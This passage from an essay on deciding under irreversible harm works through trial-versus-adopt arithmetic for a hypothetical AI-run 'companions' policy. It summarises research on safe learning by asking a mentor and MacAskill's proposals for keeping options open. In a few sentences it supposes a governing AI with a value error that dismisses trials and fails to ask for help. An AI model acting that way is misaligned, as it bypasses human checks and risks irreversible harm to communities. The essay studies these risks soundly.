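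(0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 300) = 20

This is better than never adopting it, which is worth 0. But the federation could instead try the policy in one community for *T* years, and suppose that everyone then learns for certain whether it is good. The trial community takes a tenth of the original gamble, which is worth 2. The other nine adopt the policy after *T* years if it is good and never adopt it if it is bad. The total is

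2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × (100 − *T*) = 74 − 0.72*T*

A 30-year trial is therefore worth 52.4, more than twice as much as adopting the policy everywhere at once. A trial is the better choice unless it takes longer than 75 years.

The limit of 75 years comes from a simple rule. If *p* is the probability that the policy is good and *L* is the loss if it is bad, waiting costs *p* for each year of delay and saves (1 − *p*) × *L*. It is worthwhile if

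*T* < *L* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

which here is 300 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 75. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Adopt everywhere now | 30-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 52.4 |
| The loss is 100 instead of 300 | 60 | 56.4 |
| The policy is good with probability 0.95 | 80 | 67.9 |
| A good policy is worth 2.5 a year | 140 | 140 |
| The trial misses 60 percent of bad policies | 20 | 20 |

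The last row is encouraging because a trial that never raises a false alarm is worth running if it catches more than 40 percent of bad policies. The other rows show that the answer depends heavily on how likely and how bad people think the harm is. Similarly, in a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered less than getting the ordinary values of the forest right.

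A governing AI with a value error might again set *L* close to zero and would then consider almost any trial a waste.

One community is also unlikely to provide a clear answer. By the formula used earlier for a slow harm, evidence takes about 62 years to arrive from one pair of towns and about 34 from four pairs. The total is 29 with one trial community and a 62-year wait. It rises to 40 with four communities and a 34-year wait, even though four times as many people are exposed to the possible harm.

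The gain also depends on the other communities waiting. In a 30-year trial, each waiting community can expect 5.6 and each adopter can expect only 2, so the total falls by 3.6 for every community that copies the policy at the start. If all nine do, the total is back to 20. Copying it in year 10 is even worse, because a community takes the whole risk for only 90 years of benefits. If all nine did that, the total would be 12.8.

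If these communities believed the figures, they would want to wait, and the problem would be finding one to volunteer for the trial. They might copy the policy anyway if early reports made them overconfident. With 30 years left to wait, copying looks better than waiting to anyone who is more than 91 percent sure that the policy is good. But early calm in homes with companions shouldn't make anyone more confident if those homes would be just as calm whether or not the children later had trouble running a town.

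### Learning when some mistakes are final

In the worked example, a bad trial harms one community, and the others survive and can learn from it. Computer scientists have studied a harder case, in which a learner cannot experiment safely anywhere.

Most learning algorithms work by trial and error, on the assumption that they can make up for any mistake later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger of this assumption with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two possible actions, one leading to high rewards for ever and the other to low ones. It can find out which is which only by choosing, and then it can't go back.

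*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives the learner a mentor. In each of a long series of situations, the learner can either act or ask the mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these probabilities, so even small risks add up. If every action is 99.9 percent safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them without catastrophe is only about 37 percent.

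The aim is for the learner to be nearly as safe as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, a learner that asks about a shrinking share of situations becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of situations grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides situations into many regions, and knowing the safe action in one region reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 regions and a million decisions, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 regions, so with two actions to choose from, it makes about 450,000 wrong decisions. If each wrong decision has a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner's chance of avoiding one is about one in 77,000.

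The researchers then show that the learner can succeed under two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's strategy belongs to a known set simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn when no mistake is final. The second, called "local generalization", is that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a very similar one.

The successful algorithm mostly follows the strategy that has best matched the mentor so far. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a similar enough situation, and if not, it asks the mentor. It makes few mistakes because it learns the mentor's strategy, and those mistakes are small because it asks about unfamiliar situations. Over a long enough series of situations, its chance of avoiding catastrophe comes as close as desired to the mentor's, while the share of situations in which it asks falls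 towards zero.

The 2025 sequel extends this from staying safe to doing well. The learner's actions now affect which situations it meets next, and it can never start again. Plaut and colleagues compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. A learner that ended up in Hell would be compared forever with a mentor in Heaven, while some earlier measures would have compared it only with the best it could do in Hell. Plaut and colleagues prove that the learner's average shortfall per decision approaches zero, and that it still needs to ask the mentor less and less often.

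They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a perfect way of recognising unfamiliar situations, which nobody has, and it assumes that the learner can observe everything relevant about its situation. It may also need to ask for help very often. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee allows about 32,000 requests in a million decisions if one number describes each situation, and more than 500,000 if ten numbers do. Describing a town would take far more than ten.

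### Who could be the mentor?

The guarantee depends on how good the mentor is. If the mentor shares the AI's value error, the AI can imitate the mentor perfectly and still do irreparable harm. For example, Swedish officials in the 1930s would have confidently given an AI the wrong guidance about who should have children.

When nobody has recognised an error yet, it is not obvious whom to consult about it. Future people may know better, but nobody can ask them. Another AI may have learned the same mistake. Older people who raised children without companions know what the skill involves, but they can't say how it will feel to live in a town where hardly anyone has it. People in a holdout community can usefully show what life is like without the policy, but they may be making mistakes of their own.

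The AI might also not realise that it should ask. After it has settled ten thousand quarrels between children, the next one will look familiar. Giving a companion to one more family is almost the same as giving one to the family before, but at some point too few people will know how to raise a child without one. To recognise that the situation had become unfamiliar, the AI would have to track how many people still have the skill, and somebody would first have to realise that the number matters.

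Plaut and colleagues suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) explores a version without a mentor, where the learner can abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. This helps if doing nothing is safe. A surgical robot can stop and call a surgeon, but a town has to raise its children in some way, so it can't abstain.

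The theorems can be read more hopefully, because their guarantee against catastrophe requires only that the mentor act safely, not that the mentor be wise. People who don't know whether companions are good can still insist that three towns never adopt them, or that enough adults learn to manage without them. Such rules limit the damage from an error even if nobody has identified it. But the AI can't learn from them what is good, and an AI that only matched a cautious mentor might miss many improvements.

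### MacAskill's case for keeping options open

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill defends similar caution for civilisation as a whole. He proposes that people aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but gets a good education. He argues against aiming for a particular ideal society, because earlier generations' utopias look dreadful today. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time isn't enough, because advanced AI will create many at once and people will need some way to set priorities.

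His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, debates in which better arguments win over time, and keeping a wide variety of futures possible. The last of these would help with unrecognised value errors, since people can keep alternatives open without knowing what the error is.

The list contains a tension, however, because MacAskill also wants viatopia to be hard to overturn. A society that protects its open debates and varied communities in this way has fixed at least one of its values. That may be the best value to fix, but people could be wrong about it, or about which institutions protect it.

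In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests a more practical approach, in which major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, for example after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson similarly thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, and because they were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States. Talks on a permanent arrangement started after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later.

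Expiry dates make it easier to leave a bad arrangement, but they don't make the evidence arrive any sooner. Under Jefferson's rule, the companions would come up for renewal in year 19, just before the harm can be measured, and in year 38, long after it has become irreversible. MacAskill also suggests setting the term by the amount of computing done instead of by the calendar. That might suit a treaty on AI development, but if computing sped up, the companions could come up for renewal several times before the harm could be measured.

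A better date to reconsider the companions is year 20, a town's last chance to end the policy in time. The town could suspend the policy then and wait eight years for the results. Suppose the payoffs are those of the worked example and the loss occurs only after the point of no return. For one of the ten communities, a suspension of up to eight years gives up an expected benefit of at most 0.8 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.64. It avoids a one-in-five chance of losing 30, which is an expected loss of 6. So the town should pause the companions even though it still thinks they are probably good. In practice, it would have to guess when the point of no return is. MacAskill also warns that his proposals are only sketches and that many may turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

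### What delay costs

The most direct objection to waiting is that people are harmed in the meantime. When Gambian researchers phased in the hepatitis B vaccine, thousands of children who had to wait became carriers of the virus. MacAskill recognises the dilemma and asks whether people should speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser first.

The worked example already includes these victims. Each year of the trial loses 0.72 on average, or 21.6 over 30 years, and the people who needed those years can't get them back. If a good policy saves enough lives to be worth 2.5 a year, a 30-year trial is no better than adopting the policy everywhere. If it is worth more than that, waiting is a mistake. So the objection rules out delaying some policies, but it doesn't show that delay is wrong in general. A bad policy has victims too, and they are easier to overlook because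 nobody knows who they will be.

Another objection is that an existing practice may itself be causing slow, irreversible harm, in which case caution means changing it. In 1926 the American committee on leaded petrol asked for more research, and companies kept selling the petrol in the meantime, which did irreversible harm. Sweden was also doing irreversible harm by sterilising people, and it didn't need to wait for evidence before it stopped.

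This is a good argument against treating whatever is new as the risky option. Quasi-option value belongs to the choice that is easier to reverse, which may be the new one. This would matter especially after an AI had governed for several decades, because the status quo would then be the AI's own work, and a rule that always favoured it would keep the AI's mistakes in place.

Sometimes acting and waiting are both hard to reverse. The OECD gives the example of climate change. A country can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions if warming turns out to be mild, but waiting may allow warming that nobody can undo. Delay can also let a rival pull ahead. MacAskill notes that if the United States slowed its AI development, China might race to overtake it, though he thinks most leaders would prefer a slower pace and could probably detect cheating.

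Suppose there is some chance that waiting causes the nine communities a combined irreversible loss of 270, as bad for each of them as a bad policy would be, and that adopting the policy at once would have prevented it. At a chance of 5 percent, the 30-year trial is still worth 52.4 − 13.5 = 38.9. At 12 percent, it is worth 20, the same as adopting the policy everywhere. So even a fairly small chance of irreversible loss can make waiting the worse choice, though the mere possibility of one is not enough.

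Waiting also needs a limit, because after 30 years without any sign of harm, somebody can always suggest that the harm takes 60. Suppose the trial has reduced the chance that the policy is bad from 20 percent to 2 percent. By the same rule, it is worth waiting only about six more years (300 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98), even if those years would provide a certain answer. Anyone who wanted to wait longer would have to argue that the harm was more likely or more severe than assumed here.
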